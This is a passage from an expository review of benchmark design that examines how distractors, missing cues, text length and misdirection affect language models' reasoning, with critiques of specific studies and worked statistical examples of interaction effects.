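Distractors can have much less effect in other kinds of problem. *MultiZebraLogic* adds red herrings to puzzles about who lives in which house. Some are general facts, such as "Snails are molluscs". Others look like real clues but concern something the solver doesn't have to work out, such as which person has been to Canada. The researchers generated five red herrings for each puzzle, then removed four or all five to make matched versions with one or none.

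Across all puzzle sizes, one red herring lowered o3-mini's accuracy by an average of 0.9 percentage points, and five lowered it by 3.2. The model solved small puzzles easily with or without them. On puzzles with four objects and five attributes each, five red herrings lowered its accuracy by about 15 points, with a standard error of 7, so the true effect could be far smaller or larger. GPT-4o mini, which isn't a reasoning model, lost only 1.9 points on average, but it failed many of the larger puzzles anyway and had less accuracy to lose, so the smaller drop doesn't mean it is more robust.

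No type of red herring was clearly harder for o3-mini than the others, although the maths results suggest that red herrings resembling real clues should be harder. The study may have been too small to detect a difference, with 100 puzzles per size and eight types of red herring.

The researchers also compared their puzzles with the large ones in *ZebraLogic*, on which o3-mini had scored 88 percent. It scored 42 percent on their puzzles with four objects and five attributes. Red herrings lower the score by about 15 points, which is only a third of the difference, though the researchers attribute all of it to red herrings.

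A solver program confirms that the real clues in each puzzle allow only one solution, but it doesn't check how people will read the red herrings. About 11 percent of the larger puzzles included a red herring about a person who liked watching football and also asked who played football, which a reader could confuse. The researchers later changed the red herring to watching ski jumping. The 15-point fall comes from puzzles about Danish open sandwiches, so this confusion probably didn't contribute to it.

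### Letting a language model write the distractors

Distractors made from templates are safe but repetitive, so a model may learn, for example, that sentences about shoe sizes never matter. Language models can write more varied distractors, but someone then has to check them.

In *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations*, Chatziveroglou, Yun and Kelleher (2025) had each of 13 models add background details to GSM8K problems and then solve the edited versions. They told the models not to change the solution, but reported no separate check that the answers stayed the same. Accuracy fell by 7.0 points on average. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B lost no accuracy, while Llama 3.2 3B lost 19.6 points. Because each model edited its own test, a weak model might have lost points by writing faulty problems as well as by being distracted.

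Some of the additions may even have helped the solver. In one example, a woman eats a three-egg omelette every morning, and the question is how many dozen eggs she eats in four weeks. The edit adds distractors, such as the fact that she is a fitness enthusiast, but it also adds an instruction to consider her daily consumption and the number of weeks, which is a cue to the method.

Each experiment used only 56 problems, so one problem is worth 1.8 percentage points of accuracy and small differences between models mean little. Chatziveroglou and colleagues found that the losses did not grow with the number of reasoning steps, unlike in GSM-DC, but 56 problems spread over many lengths could easily be too few to show such a trend. They also filled up to 90 percent of the space available for a prompt with unrelated documents, which cut accuracy by an average of 55.9 points across ten models. The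 length of the added text may have contributed as much to that drop as its irrelevance.

*Iterative LLM-Based Generation and Refinement of Distracting Conditions in Math Word Problems* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used more checks. GPT-3.5-turbo first added a fact to a GSM8K problem. Further prompts were then used to check whether the fact introduced a new quantity, made the problem harder, fitted the story, left the reasoning unchanged and kept the pronouns clear. If an edit failed a check, the model received an explanation and tried again.

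One successful edit added the fact that a medium pizza has 12 slices to a problem about a man who buys two large and two small pizzas and eats them all. The checks also caught some bad edits. In a problem about a girl saving for a wallet, an extra $2 from her grandparents reduced the amount she still needed from $5 to $3. Another edit gave a car salesman 12 bonus points, one for every two cars sold, which implied about 24 sales when the rest of the problem implied 27.

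A solver can tell that other facts are irrelevant only by checking them. In an example that the researchers gave the model to imitate, five friends split a $25 bill, and the added fact is a $5 service fee on bills over $26. The fee doesn't change the answer, but a careful solver has to compare the bill with the $26 limit. This extra step makes the fee closer to new evidence than to a distractor.

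The edits lowered the accuracy of Llama2-7B from 62.0 to 40.2 percent, while two earlier sets of edited problems lowered it only to about 56 percent. Yang, Li and colleagues take the larger fall as a sign of better distractors. But faulty problems would also produce a larger fall, and GPT-3.5-turbo was not a reliable judge. Its published explanation for rejecting one problem refers to a three-digit serial number that is not in the problem. The researchers argue that the solutions need no further check because they instructed the model to preserve them. Having people solve a random sample of the edited problems would have shown how often the model followed that instruction.

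## Telling distraction apart from length and from misdirection

Suppose a designer adds "Twelve of the afternoon rolls have seeds on top" to the problem about Nadia's bags, and a model's accuracy falls. The model may have used the irrelevant number in its calculation. But the sentence also makes the text longer, and if it comes just before "She packs them into bags of 6", it moves two essential facts further apart. Other added sentences can lower accuracy by supporting a second answer.

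Each of these explanations needs its own control. To control for length, the designer can write a neutral version, as Qu and Gomes did, with a sentence of equal length such as "Her neighbour practises the violin on most weekday evenings." The two sentences should have the same number of tokens, the words or pieces of words that models read. For distance, the designer should put both sentences in the same place, so that the essential facts stay equally far from each other and from the question. For rival answers, people who don't know the intended answer can solve the edited item and report whether the text supports any other answer. If accuracy is then lower with the sentence about seeded rolls than with the one about the violin, the content of the sentence is the likely cause.

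### Longer text without distracting content

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested whether extra length by itself harms performance. They put the evidence at the start of the prompt, the question at the end and filler in between. With essays as filler and about 7,000 tokens of text, Llama 3.1 8B lost more than half of its 96 percent accuracy at adding three numbers from a list of 50. It could still find the evidence. With 30,000 tokens of text, it copied out the evidence and question perfectly for 970 of 1,000 general knowledge questions from the MMLU benchmark, yet its accuracy fell by 24.2 percent. Scores also fell when the evidence came right before the question, so the distance between them was not the only cause.

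Essays might distract a model, so the researchers also used blank space. The results varied widely. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on GSM8K, while Gemini gained 6.2. Claude 3.5 fell 67.6 points on MMLU, to 14.6 percent. Guessing among four options would give 25 percent, so Claude was probably failing to give usable answers.

Blank space is a poor neutral filler. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) compared several kinds of filler on MMLU using a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The model scored 59.1 percent without filler, 57.5 percent with about 4,000 tokens of neutral text, and 36.0 percent with the same amount of blank space.

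Du and colleagues also hid the filler from the model, while numbering the remaining words as if it were still there. Accuracy still fell, but the cause may be the long gap in the numbering, which models do not meet in training, rather than length itself. Liu repeated this on a simpler task, finding one stated fact in a text of 32,000 tokens. Hiding the filler lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's score by 46 points, but leaving the same filler visible did not lower it. Visible, neutral text is therefore a better control. Liu did not test visible filler on MMLU beyond about 4,000 tokens, so longer filler may still lower accuracy on problems that need reasoning.

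### Sentences that offer a second answer

In Liu's main experiment, five models with up to 3 billion parameters had to supply a code stated in one sentence, the evidence, such as "The secret code of the river is 4821". Every version of an item had the same length and the evidence in the same position, but the surrounding text was either neutral or made of similar sentences about codes. At lengths of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored at least 96 percent with neutral text and 11 to 21 percent with the similar sentences.

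However, some of these sentences gave the river a different code, and nothing in the text marked 4821 as the right one. These conflicting sentences leave the question without a single correct answer, so they are not distractors. In texts of up to 2,048 tokens, accuracy was 97 to 100 percent without a conflicting code and 25 to 52 percent with at least one. Sentences that only resembled the evidence did little harm at these lengths. All the longer texts contained conflicts, so their results cannot show whether resemblance alone lowers accuracy in longer texts.

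Even an ideal reader would do worse with conflicting codes. If there are *n* rivals and no reason to prefer any code, the intended one has a probability of 1/(*n* + 1). Liu measures the loss as

loss = ln(probability of the intended code without added text / probability with it)

An ideal reader loses ln(*n* + 1) when there are *n* rivals, which is 0.69 with one rival and 1.10 with two. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 1.37 and 2.24 in texts of 2,048 tokens, so the ambiguity of the text accounts for about half of its loss.

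*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) has a similar problem. It always adds 50 sentences and varies how many of them repeat the evidence with a different number. Accuracy was 100 percent with no such decoys, 67 percent with one and 33 percent with two. A reader who picked randomly among the conflicting numbers would score 100, 50 and 33 percent.

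*MUDDLE* (2026) separates the effect of length from that of topic similarity by adding whole documents to a source document. The added documents are either related or unrelated to the source and match in length. People first check that the related ones do not contain the answer. GPT-5-mini scored lower with related documents and close to normal with unrelated ones, but the effect was small and differed between models. A document without the answer can still suggest a wrong answer, so a test designer would need to check for that separately.

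### Three kinds of load in one puzzle

Kaiser and colleagues released their CogniLoad puzzles in 2025 and presented them at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. They based the puzzles' adjustable settings on cognitive load theory, which John Sweller and colleagues began developing in the late 1980s to guide teaching. Cognitive load is the demand a task places on working memory. IEEE's *Cognitive load* explains that working memory holds only a few things at once. The theory divides cognitive load into three parts. Intrinsic load comes from the number of things a person has to relate to one another, extraneous load comes from irrelevant or badly presented material, and germane load is the effort of building a useful understanding of the task.

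A CogniLoad puzzle describes several people, lists statements that change them, and asks about one person at the end. In a published example, Brent starts with green socks and purple gloves, and last listened to classical music. The first statement makes everyone in green socks listen to electronic music. The second gives yellow gloves to everyone who wears purple gloves and last listened to classical music. Brent has just switched to electronic music, so he keeps his purple gloves. A solver who checks the second statement against Brent's starting description will wrongly give him yellow gloves.

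The puzzle generator has three settings:

- **Intrinsic difficulty (*d*)** runs from 1 to 10. It sets how many people and attributes there are, and how many conditions and changes a statement can have.
- **Length (*N*)** is the number of statements: 20, 50, 100 or 250. It stands in for germane load, because a longer puzzle requires the solver to keep track of changes for longer.
- **Density (*ρ*)** is the share of statements that change the person in the question, from 5 to 95 percent. The rest are distractors, and a lower *ρ* means more of them.

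The distractors look just like the relevant statements, so a solver has to check each one against the person's current state. The comparison with human memory is only an analogy, as Kaiser and colleagues acknowledge, but the puzzles are useful without it.

They tested 22 reasoning models on all 140 combinations of settings. Thirteen open models each attempted 100 puzzles per combination, and the other nine, including GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each attempted 10.

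| Model | Difficulty, 1 → 10 | Statements, 20 → 250 | Relevant share, low → high |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100 → 82 | 100 → 76 | 97 → 91 |
| o3 | 96 → 80 | 99 → 68 | 93 → 88 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 82 → 36 | 89 → 27 | 61 → 64 |

*Percentage of correct answers, averaged over the other two settings.*

Length had the largest effect, and only GPT-5 and o3 stayed above 50 percent with 250 statements. Twelve of the 22 models had fallen below 50 percent by difficulty 5. Density, the share of statements that were relevant, had a smaller and often U-shaped effect. Many models did worst when 25 to 50 percent of the statements were relevant, and better with either more or fewer distractors.

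Because the total number of statements is fixed, each distractor removed is replaced by a relevant statement. In a puzzle with 100 statements, going from 5 to 95 percent relevant cuts the distractors from 95 to 5 but raises the number of changes to the person in question from 5 to 95. Removing distractors therefore also adds work, so the U-shape does not mean that adding distractors can help.

GSM-DC has the opposite problem, since it keeps the solution fixed but its text grows with every distractor. To keep both the length and the evidence constant, a designer has to start with neutral filler and replace it with distractors. CogniLoad has no neutral filler, but its settings allow a better comparison than the averages. Puzzles with 50 statements (50 percent relevant), 100 statements (25 percent) and 250 statements (10 percent) differ in length, but all have 25 relevant statements, with 25,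 75 and 225 distractors.

Kaiser and colleagues summarise each model's results with a formula:

P(correct) = σ(*a*₀ + *a*₁*d* + *a*₂ log₁₀ *N* + *a*₃*ρ* + *a*₄*ρ*²)

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Rasch model, and *ρ* is the fraction of statements that are relevant. When *a*₄ is positive, accuracy is lowest at *ρ* = −*a*₃ / (2*a*₄). The hardest mixture has about 45 percent relevant statements for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and 63 percent for GPT-5.

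The formula has no term for an interaction between two settings. In a further analysis presented at ICLR, Kaiser and colleagues found that difficulty and length together lowered accuracy in 17 of the 22 models by more than their separate effects predicted. They also found that distractors did more harm in difficult puzzles. GPT-5 and o3 showed no detectable interaction, but they solved only a tenth as many puzzles as the open models, so an interaction would have been harder to detect.

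The effect of length is also hard to isolate, because longer puzzles usually have more relevant statements as well as more text, and each model had a limit of about 32,000 tokens for the puzzle and its answer combined. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached this limit on 268 of the 350 longest puzzles. Across its 1,400 puzzles, it reached the limit 317 times and gave a wrong answer only 32 times. GPT-5 reached the limit 32 times and gave a wrong answer 72 times. Gemini therefore scored low on long puzzles mostly because it wrote too much, and a higher limit might have changed its ranking.

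### Random text and hard negatives

*Lost in the Noise*, from January 2026, covers a wider range of tasks. Its benchmark, NoisyBench, adds distractors to 11 existing tests of reasoning, document-based question answering, tool use and alignment (whether a model behaves as intended). The distractor is a random document, an unrelated chat or a *hard negative*, which here means a passage that a language model wrote to resemble the question without helping to answer it.

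| Model | Nothing added | Random document | Random chat | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

*Harmonic mean of scores on the 11 tests.*

The researchers highlight falls of up to 80 percent. That figure is for the smallest model in the table and depends on the harmonic mean (11 divided by the sum of 1/score), which a single score near zero can lower sharply. This model's score on a test of using tools in retail fell from 10.2 to 0.8, which accounts for most of its overall drop. With an ordinary average, the losses are smaller but still large, at 45 percent for this model and 29 percent instead of 38 for Gemini.

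The drops also varied by test. Hard negatives lowered Gemini's score from 87.7 to 83.2 on a maths competition, but from 84.0 to 33.0 on a test that requires combining facts from several documents. In the second kind of test, a passage written to resemble the question may well contain a plausible wrong answer. The researchers filtered out passages that might help the solver, but this filter does not rule out passages that support a wrong answer.

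The paper also reports that random text made models misaligned, citing Gemini's fall from 94.0 to 60.5 on BBQ, a test of social bias. But 60.5 is the score with hard negatives, and Gemini scored 90.0 with a random document.

The researchers grouped the added texts by similarity to the question to separate the effect of similarity from that of length. Accuracy fell and reasoning grew longer as similarity increased, but longer distractors did not lead to longer reasoning. This suggests that models use extra reasoning to check material that looks relevant. However, the most similar group probably consists largely of hard negatives, so rival answers in those texts could produce the same pattern.

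Neither different prompts nor automated methods of revising the prompt or keeping notes helped much. Fine-tuning on example answers usually made models worse. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, worked better. With hard negatives, rewarding correct answers raised Qwen3-4B's average from 24.6 to 31.5, and an extra reward for quoting or paraphrasing the useful information raised it to 33.4. The larger Qwen3-30B-A3B improved less, from 41.6 to 42.3 with the first reward and 44.4 with both.

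### When the misleading facts are relevant

*Misdirection* means arranging true and relevant facts so that they suggest a wrong conclusion. A test designer can delete a distractor without removing any support for the answer, but a misleading fact may be evidence the reader needs.

*WORTH Benchmark* (Zou and Xu, 2026) gives an example from a mystery used to test models. Geng Baishun limps on his left leg after a fight and walks with a crutch under his left arm. People normally hold a crutch on the side opposite the injury. He is faking the limp, and the crutch has another purpose, but the fight seems to explain both so well that a reader may not look closely.

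Their pilot, published in October 2026, used two original Chinese mysteries of 120 and 134 sentences. Models had to choose the key sentences and name the people who took part in the crime. Six models read the first story and eight read the second, five times each. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of these 70 runs, 67 produced answers that the researchers could score.

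On the second story, 31 of 37 scorable runs named the same three wrong people, and 16 of those named no one else. The models also favoured evidence of guilt. Of two adjacent sentences, one cast suspicion on a character and the other supported an alibi. Models chose the sentence that cast suspicion as a key clue in 25 runs and the alibi sentence in none.

Like *DetectBench*, WORTH scores clues separately from answers, and finding more clues did not guarantee a better answer. In one run, Kimi K3 found 10 of the 20 key sentences but named five people, all of them wrong. In another run, GPT-5.6 Sol found only five key sentences but named two of the three culprits and nobody else.

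An ambiguous question may explain the agreement on two of the three wrong people more simply than misdirection does. The second story revisits the death from the first, and the question asks who took part in the homicide without specifying which death. The narrator's father and Director Huang were correct answers to the first story, so a model that named them may have been answering about the earlier death. The third person, Jia Changgeng, was not a correct answer to either story, so he is a clearer case of misdirection. Of the 15 runs that found at least one real culprit, 13 also accused him.

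The alibi result is uncertain too. The sentence accounts for the character's whereabouts only "most of the time", and the instructions were to list sentences about motives, methods or the identity of participants, which favours incriminating evidence. A model could have identified the alibi and still left it out of its list.

The pilot used only two stories, so it cannot show how common these errors are. Thousands of people have played the mysteries online, but Zou and Xu had not yet prepared those results, so the pilot has no human comparison. If most people accuse Jia too, the error reflects the story more than the models. The pilot also lacks a version without the misdirection. A writer could produce one by keeping every fact but giving the alibi and the crutch as much prominence as the suspicious behaviour. If models then stopped accusing Jia, the arrangement of the facts would be the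 likely cause of the error.

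## Varying cues and distractors together

A model might handle missing cues or distractors separately but fail when a text has both problems. In the fern story, the word "so" and the second mention of weed killer make the cause easy to find, even with distractors present. Without those cues, the radio and the price might mislead the model more. A test designer can check this with a *two-by-two design*, in which every item appears in four matched versions: full, cue-reduced, distractor-added and both.

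Earlier experiments give some reason to expect a combined effect. Distractors hurt performance more in GSM-DC problems with longer solutions and in the more difficult CogniLoad puzzles. But neither benchmark removes cues, and Yamin and colleagues varied cues without adding distractors.

### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 200 items in all four versions, with these invented results:

| | Cues kept | Cues removed |
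|---|---|---|
| No distractors | 180 right (90%) | 140 right (70%) |
| Distractors added | 160 right (80%) | 90 right (45%) |

Removing the cues costs 20 percentage points on its own, and adding distractors costs 10. If these effects simply added up, the model would score 90 − 20 − 10 = 60 percent on the version with both edits. It scores 45 percent. The interaction is the difference:

interaction = both − cue-reduced − distractor-added + full = 45 − 70 − 80 + 90 = −15 points

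Distractors lower the score by 10 points when the cues are present and by 25 points when they are missing. One possible explanation is that the model was using the cues to ignore the distractors.

However, the size of the interaction depends on the scale used to measure accuracy. Statisticians often use log-odds instead of percentage points. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the chance of a correct answer divided by the chance of a wrong one.

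| Version | Accuracy | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 90% | 9.00 | 2.20 |
| Distractor-added | 80% | 4.00 | 1.39 |
| Cue-reduced | 70% | 2.33 | 0.85 |
| Both, predicted | 51% | 1.04 | 0.04 |
| Both, observed | 45% | 0.82 | −0.20 |

On this scale, removing the cues lowers the score by 1.35 and adding distractors lowers it by 0.81. Subtracting both from 2.20 gives 0.04, or about 51 percent. The observed score is only 6 points below that prediction, so most of the 15-point interaction has disappeared.

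If we treat the four scores as independent samples, which is only roughly right, the interaction is −15 percentage points with a standard error of 6, or −0.24 in log-odds with a standard error of 0.36. The log-odds interaction could easily be chance. Two analysts using different scales could therefore report a clear interaction and no detectable interaction from the same 800 answers.

Log-odds fit the Rasch model, in which each edit would add a fixed amount to an item's difficulty *b*. They also account for how little a score can change near 100 percent. Percentage points are better for a developer who wants to know how many answers will go wrong, since the extra failures occur whichever scale is used.

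### What it means to call the axes separate

A designer can remove cues without adding distractors, but whether the effects of these two edits interact depends on the scale used to measure performance. Researchers should therefore choose the scale before they see the results. If they find no interaction in log-odds, they can conclude that the effects add up in log-odds, but not that they are independent in general.

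Some interactions remain under any rescaling that still gives higher accuracy a higher value. For example, if the model had scored 75 percent on the version with both edits, distractors would lower accuracy when the cues are present and raise it when they are missing. No such rescaling can remove that reversal.

Effects that add up perfectly do not prove that the two edits test different abilities either. Both edits could place fixed demands on the same ability, such as keeping track of which facts matter. Testing many models would give better evidence. If removing cues lowers some models' scores a lot and adding distractors lowers them only a little, while other models show the opposite pattern, a single ability is a poor explanation.

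Scores near the maximum can also look like an interaction between cues and distractors. If a model gets nearly every full item right with or without distractors, as o3-mini did on the small puzzles in *MultiZebraLogic*, the designer can't tell whether the cues kept the distractors from lowering its score or the items were just too easy. Scores close to chance create a similar problem.

To test whether two edits interact, researchers have to compare the fall in scores when both are applied with the fall expected from adding their separate effects. *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), a system that automatically modifies benchmark questions, produced versions of CLadder questions with irrelevant information, with a counterfactual change, or with two types of change at once. Models scored lower on the versions with two types, but that would also happen if the separate effects simply added up.

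### Comparing versions item by item

In the worked example, the model gets 180 full items right and 140 cue-reduced ones. These totals do not reveal which items changed. Suppose the details are as follows:

| | Cue-reduced version right | Cue-reduced version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Full version right | 134 | 46 |
| Full version wrong | 6 | 14 |

The model loses 46 items and gains 6, a net fall of 40 items or 20 percentage points. The other 148 items have the same result in both versions, so they say nothing about which version is harder. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes/no results, uses only the 52 that changed:

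χ² = (46 − 6)² / (46 + 6) = 30.8

If removing cues made no difference, each item whose result changed would be as likely to go from wrong to right as from right to wrong. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 46 to 6 among those 52 items would then be about 1 in 100 million. Pairing also makes the estimate of the fall more precise, with a standard error of 3.3 points rather than the 3.9 expected if the two versions had used different items.

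The gains matter too, because losing 60 items and gaining 20 would produce the same net fall but suggest that the edit did more than make the items harder. Some cues may have misled the model, or its answers may vary at random. A designer can check for random variation by running the full version twice. If many results differ between the two runs, the designer should run each version several times and compare how often the model gets each item right.

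The same approach works for the interaction. The designer scores each version 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, then calculates both − cue-reduced − distractor-added + full for every item. An item that the model fails only when both edits are present scores −1. An item that it fails in every edited version scores +1, because either edit alone already reduces the score to 0 and adding the other can't lower it further. The average in the worked example is −0.15, the same 15 points as before. To estimate the uncertainty, the designer can repeatedly draw items at random, keeping the four versions of each item together.

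For log-odds, researchers usually fit a formula to all the answers at once:

log-odds of a correct answer to item *i* = β₀ + β₁*C* + β₂*D* + β₃*CD* + *u*ᵢ

*C* is 1 if the cues are missing and 0 otherwise, *D* is 1 if there are distractors and 0 otherwise, and *u*ᵢ accounts for differences in difficulty between items. The interaction is β₃, and leaving out *u*ᵢ can distort it because the log-odds of an average score are not the average of the items' log-odds.

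*Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) used this type of statistical model to compare people and language models on conditional sentences. Each item and each participant had a separate starting level, and each language model counted as one participant. The interaction between prompt type and participant type was −3.19, which means that the factor by which the experimental prompts changed the odds of a correct answer was 0.04 times as large for language models as for people.

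### Keeping the four versions comparable

A two-by-two design fails if one of its comparisons also changes a third factor. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026), a study of Google's Gemma 4, corrected this mistake. It tested whether a header that presents text as authoritative affects the model's preference for whatever comes first, and whether that effect depends on the wording of the text. The original test compared conditions that also differed in their number of cues, so the researchers replaced it with one whose conditions had no cues.

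Deleting cues or adding distractors also changes the length of the text. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), a study of false statements by language models, keeps the length the same by neutralising words instead of deleting them. A model represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding, and the researchers replaced the embeddings of selected words with an average one. They took questions that a model had answered wrongly, and found one cue in each that favoured the right answer and another that favoured the wrong one. They then tested the model on each question with neither cue neutralised, with each cue neutralised separately, and with both neutralised. As a control, they neutralised random words that took up the same number of tokens, from a similar part of the question where possible.

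Models recovered the right answer when the researchers neutralised the misleading cue but kept the helpful one. This suggests that the effect of deleting one cue depends on which others remain. But the researchers chose pairs of cues with strong opposite effects, so the result doesn't show how common such pairs are. The model had also already failed every question, so losing a helpful cue could not lower its accuracy.

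Refusals can also distort a comparison. *EnigmaForge* (Eisner, 2026) generated logic puzzles hidden in collections of old documents and compared three versions within each of 120 puzzle families: one with the question stated, one with no question, and one in formal notation. DeepSeek 4.1 Flash scored 37 points lower without the question than with it, while GPT-6 Sol scored 14 points higher. Content filters blocked Claude Opus 5 on all 120 puzzles in formal notation but on only some of those in prose. Counting blocked puzzles as wrong answers would have made the notation look impossible for that model. In a two-by-two design, an evaluator should report refusals separately for each version and compare accuracy on the items that the model answered in all four versions.

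### Hiding clues in a word game

*From Reasoning Depth to Reasoning Breadth* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) introduces MPAR-Bench, which has both missing clues and distractors. The benchmark is based on the party game Just One, in which players write one-word clues and another player guesses the hidden word. For example, "queen", "clock" and "board" could lead to "chess". The benchmark has 500 items in English and 500 in Chinese.

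The researchers made the items harder in four ways. They hid some of the clues, added misleading or irrelevant words, shuffled the clues, or used clues that take an extra step to connect to the answer. ("Buckingham" might replace "queen", for instance.) These are the English results for models that reasoned before answering:

| Model | Standard | Clues hidden | Distractors | Extra step | Shuffled |
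|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.8 | 67.2 | 76.7 | 77.6 | 86.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.0 | 53.6 | 56.8 | 69.6 | 73.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.6 | 56.8 | 60.8 | 68.0 | 80.8 |
| Qwen3-max | 73.2 | 56.0 | 43.2 | 59.2 | 68.8 |
| Kimi K2 | 71.6 | 49.6 | 49.6 | 61.6 | 69.6 |
| Seed 2 Pro | 71.4 | 47.2 | 43.2 | 68.8 | 67.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 69.8 | 40.8 | 44.8 | 57.6 | 64.8 |

*Percentage of correct answers.*

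Averaged over these seven models, accuracy in English was nearly the same with hidden clues (53.0 percent) as with distractors (53.6 percent), although Xie and colleagues describe hidden clues as the most damaging change in English. The gap was much larger in Chinese, where the same models averaged 47.5 percent with hidden clues and 60.9 percent with distractors, compared with 64.6 percent on standard items. GPT-5.2 scored slightly higher with Chinese distractors than without them. These results don't show which change is harder in general.

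These results also can't show whether hiding clues and adding distractors interact, because no item has both. The researchers divided the items among the four changes, so each change applies to a different quarter of the benchmark, about 125 items per language. Some of the differences between columns may therefore come from the items themselves. With groups this small, a gap between two columns has a standard error of about 6 points for a single model. A fairer comparison would apply all four changes to every item, or at least report the standard score separately for each quarter.

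Treating hidden clues as missing cues has a more basic problem. The researchers removed clues that duplicated others, so that each remaining clue would add something new. Hiding a clue is therefore likely to remove evidence that the other clues don't provide. For example, without "queen", the words "clock" and "board" fit "school" about as well as they fit "chess".

Two master's students checked 250 of the original items and judged that 92.8 percent had a single clear answer. The paper reports no such check for items with hidden clues, so some wrong answers on those items may be reasonable guesses from incomplete evidence. In another test, Seed 2 Pro's accuracy rose with the number of clues, though the gains shrank as clues were added, as one would expect if each clue narrowed the choice.

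In *EnigmaForge*, as in *ZebraLogic*, a program confirms that each puzzle has only one solution and needs every clue, so hiding any clue would leave more than one solution. Nobody can prove that an answer in a word game is unique, but people could solve the items with cues removed and report every answer that fits.

The distractors in MPAR-Bench raise a similar question, because a misleading word might support another answer. The published prompt may add to the difficulty. Its instruction to explain how "each related clue word" connects to the answer allows for unrelated words, but it also requires the model to connect each clue word. If the researchers used the same prompt for items with distractors, they were asking the model to connect its answer to unrelated words.

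### Crossing meaningless names with irrelevant text

In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) tested the two changes separately and together. They gave more than 20 models questions about colliders, in which two independent causes can each produce the same effect, as rain and a sprinkler can each make a lawn wet. The original questions used stories about the economy, society and the weather. The researchers replaced the meaningful names with random strings such as "u8jzPde0Ig", added irrelevant text, or did both. They ran the original and the three altered versions with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of eight conditions.

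A typical question is how likely one of the causes is, from 0 to 100, given what has been observed. These questions have no single correct answer, because the stories don't specify how common or how strong each cause is. The study therefore measures whether a model's answers are consistent with one another rather than whether they are accurate.

One measure is explaining away. If the lawn is wet and you learn that it rained, the sprinkler becomes a less likely explanation. The researchers calculate the size of this effect as

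P(sprinkler on, given a wet lawn and no rain) − P(sprinkler on, given a wet lawn and rain)

It was about 0.1 for people and usually much larger for the models. Irrelevant text reduced it in many models, and step-by-step reasoning largely restored it.

Dettki and colleagues also tested whether a simple formula could reproduce all of a model's answers:

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − *b*)(1 − *m*₁)^C₁ (1 − *m*₂)^C₂

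Here *C*₁ and *C*₂ are each 1 if the cause is present and 0 if it is absent, *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the strengths of the causes, and *b* is the chance that something unmentioned produces the effect. If *b* is 0.1 and both strengths are 0.8, the effect's probability is 10 percent with neither cause, 82 percent with one and about 96 percent with both. The researchers chose the values that best matched each model's answers in each condition. A large remaining error means the model's answers did not reflect one consistent view of the causes.

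The irrelevant text increased this error, especially when the names were meaningless. This looks like the interaction between distractors and missing cues that a test designer would look for, but the paper shows the errors only as charts, so the size of the effect is hard to judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro was nearly unaffected in all eight conditions. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite varied a lot when it answered immediately and much less when it reasoned first.

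Other features of the edits could explain part of the pattern. Random strings of ten characters are awkward to read, and Khouja and colleagues found that strange spelling alone lowered people's scores on language puzzles by several points. Invented words such as "wug" would be a better replacement because they are unfamiliar but easy to read. The irrelevant text also made the prompts longer. Some of it was filler in imitation Latin, and some came from the other stories, such as a sentence about interest rates. In a prompt full of random strings, that sentence may stand out as the only part with a familiar meaning.

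The comparison with people covers only the original stories, which were all that the 48 students saw in the human study, published by Rehder and a colleague in 2017. Their answers cannot show whether irrelevant text or meaningless names would disturb people too. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026) varies five sources of difficulty, including the number of distractors and their similarity to the target. It predicts that people will be slower and less accurate as distractors increase, and will make more errors when the distractors come from the same subject area, but it also leaves testing this in people for later.

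### Removing shared words from a long text

Many tests of how models handle long texts hide one relevant sentence, the "needle", in a lot of irrelevant text. The question often repeats words from the needle, so a model can find the needle by matching words. Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025) removed most of this overlap in *NOLIMA*. In one example, the needle is that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. Answering correctly requires knowing that the opera house is in Dresden.

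Llama 3.3 70B answered 97.3 percent of such questions correctly in short texts and 42.7 percent in texts of 32,000 tokens. GPT-4o fell from 99.3 to 69.7 percent. The high scores in short texts are useful because they show that the models knew the necessary facts, so ignorance cannot explain the fall. (Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.)

When the question repeated the needle's own words, Llama's accuracy stayed close to perfect even at 32,000 tokens. Long text greatly reduced accuracy only when those shared words were missing. This interaction between text length and shared words is too strong to be removed by measuring accuracy on a different scale.

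The cause of the fall is less certain, because the easier question also requires less knowledge. Answering who lives next to the Semper Opera House does not require knowing which city it is in. The fall may come from having to search a long text and make an inference at once, rather than from the lack of a shared word. A designer could separate these explanations by adding "The Semper Opera House is in Dresden" next to the needle and keeping the question about Dresden. The text would then supply the missing link, though it would also restore a shared word.

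Modarressi and colleagues also added a sentence that shared the question's key word but was irrelevant to the answer, such as one that mentions Dresden in passing, and scores fell further. In this test, a word shared with the question is a cue when it is in the needle and a distraction when it is elsewhere. Completing the two-by-two design would mean keeping the text at one length and putting the shared word in the needle, in an irrelevant sentence, in both or in neither.

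### Hard sets that do not form axes

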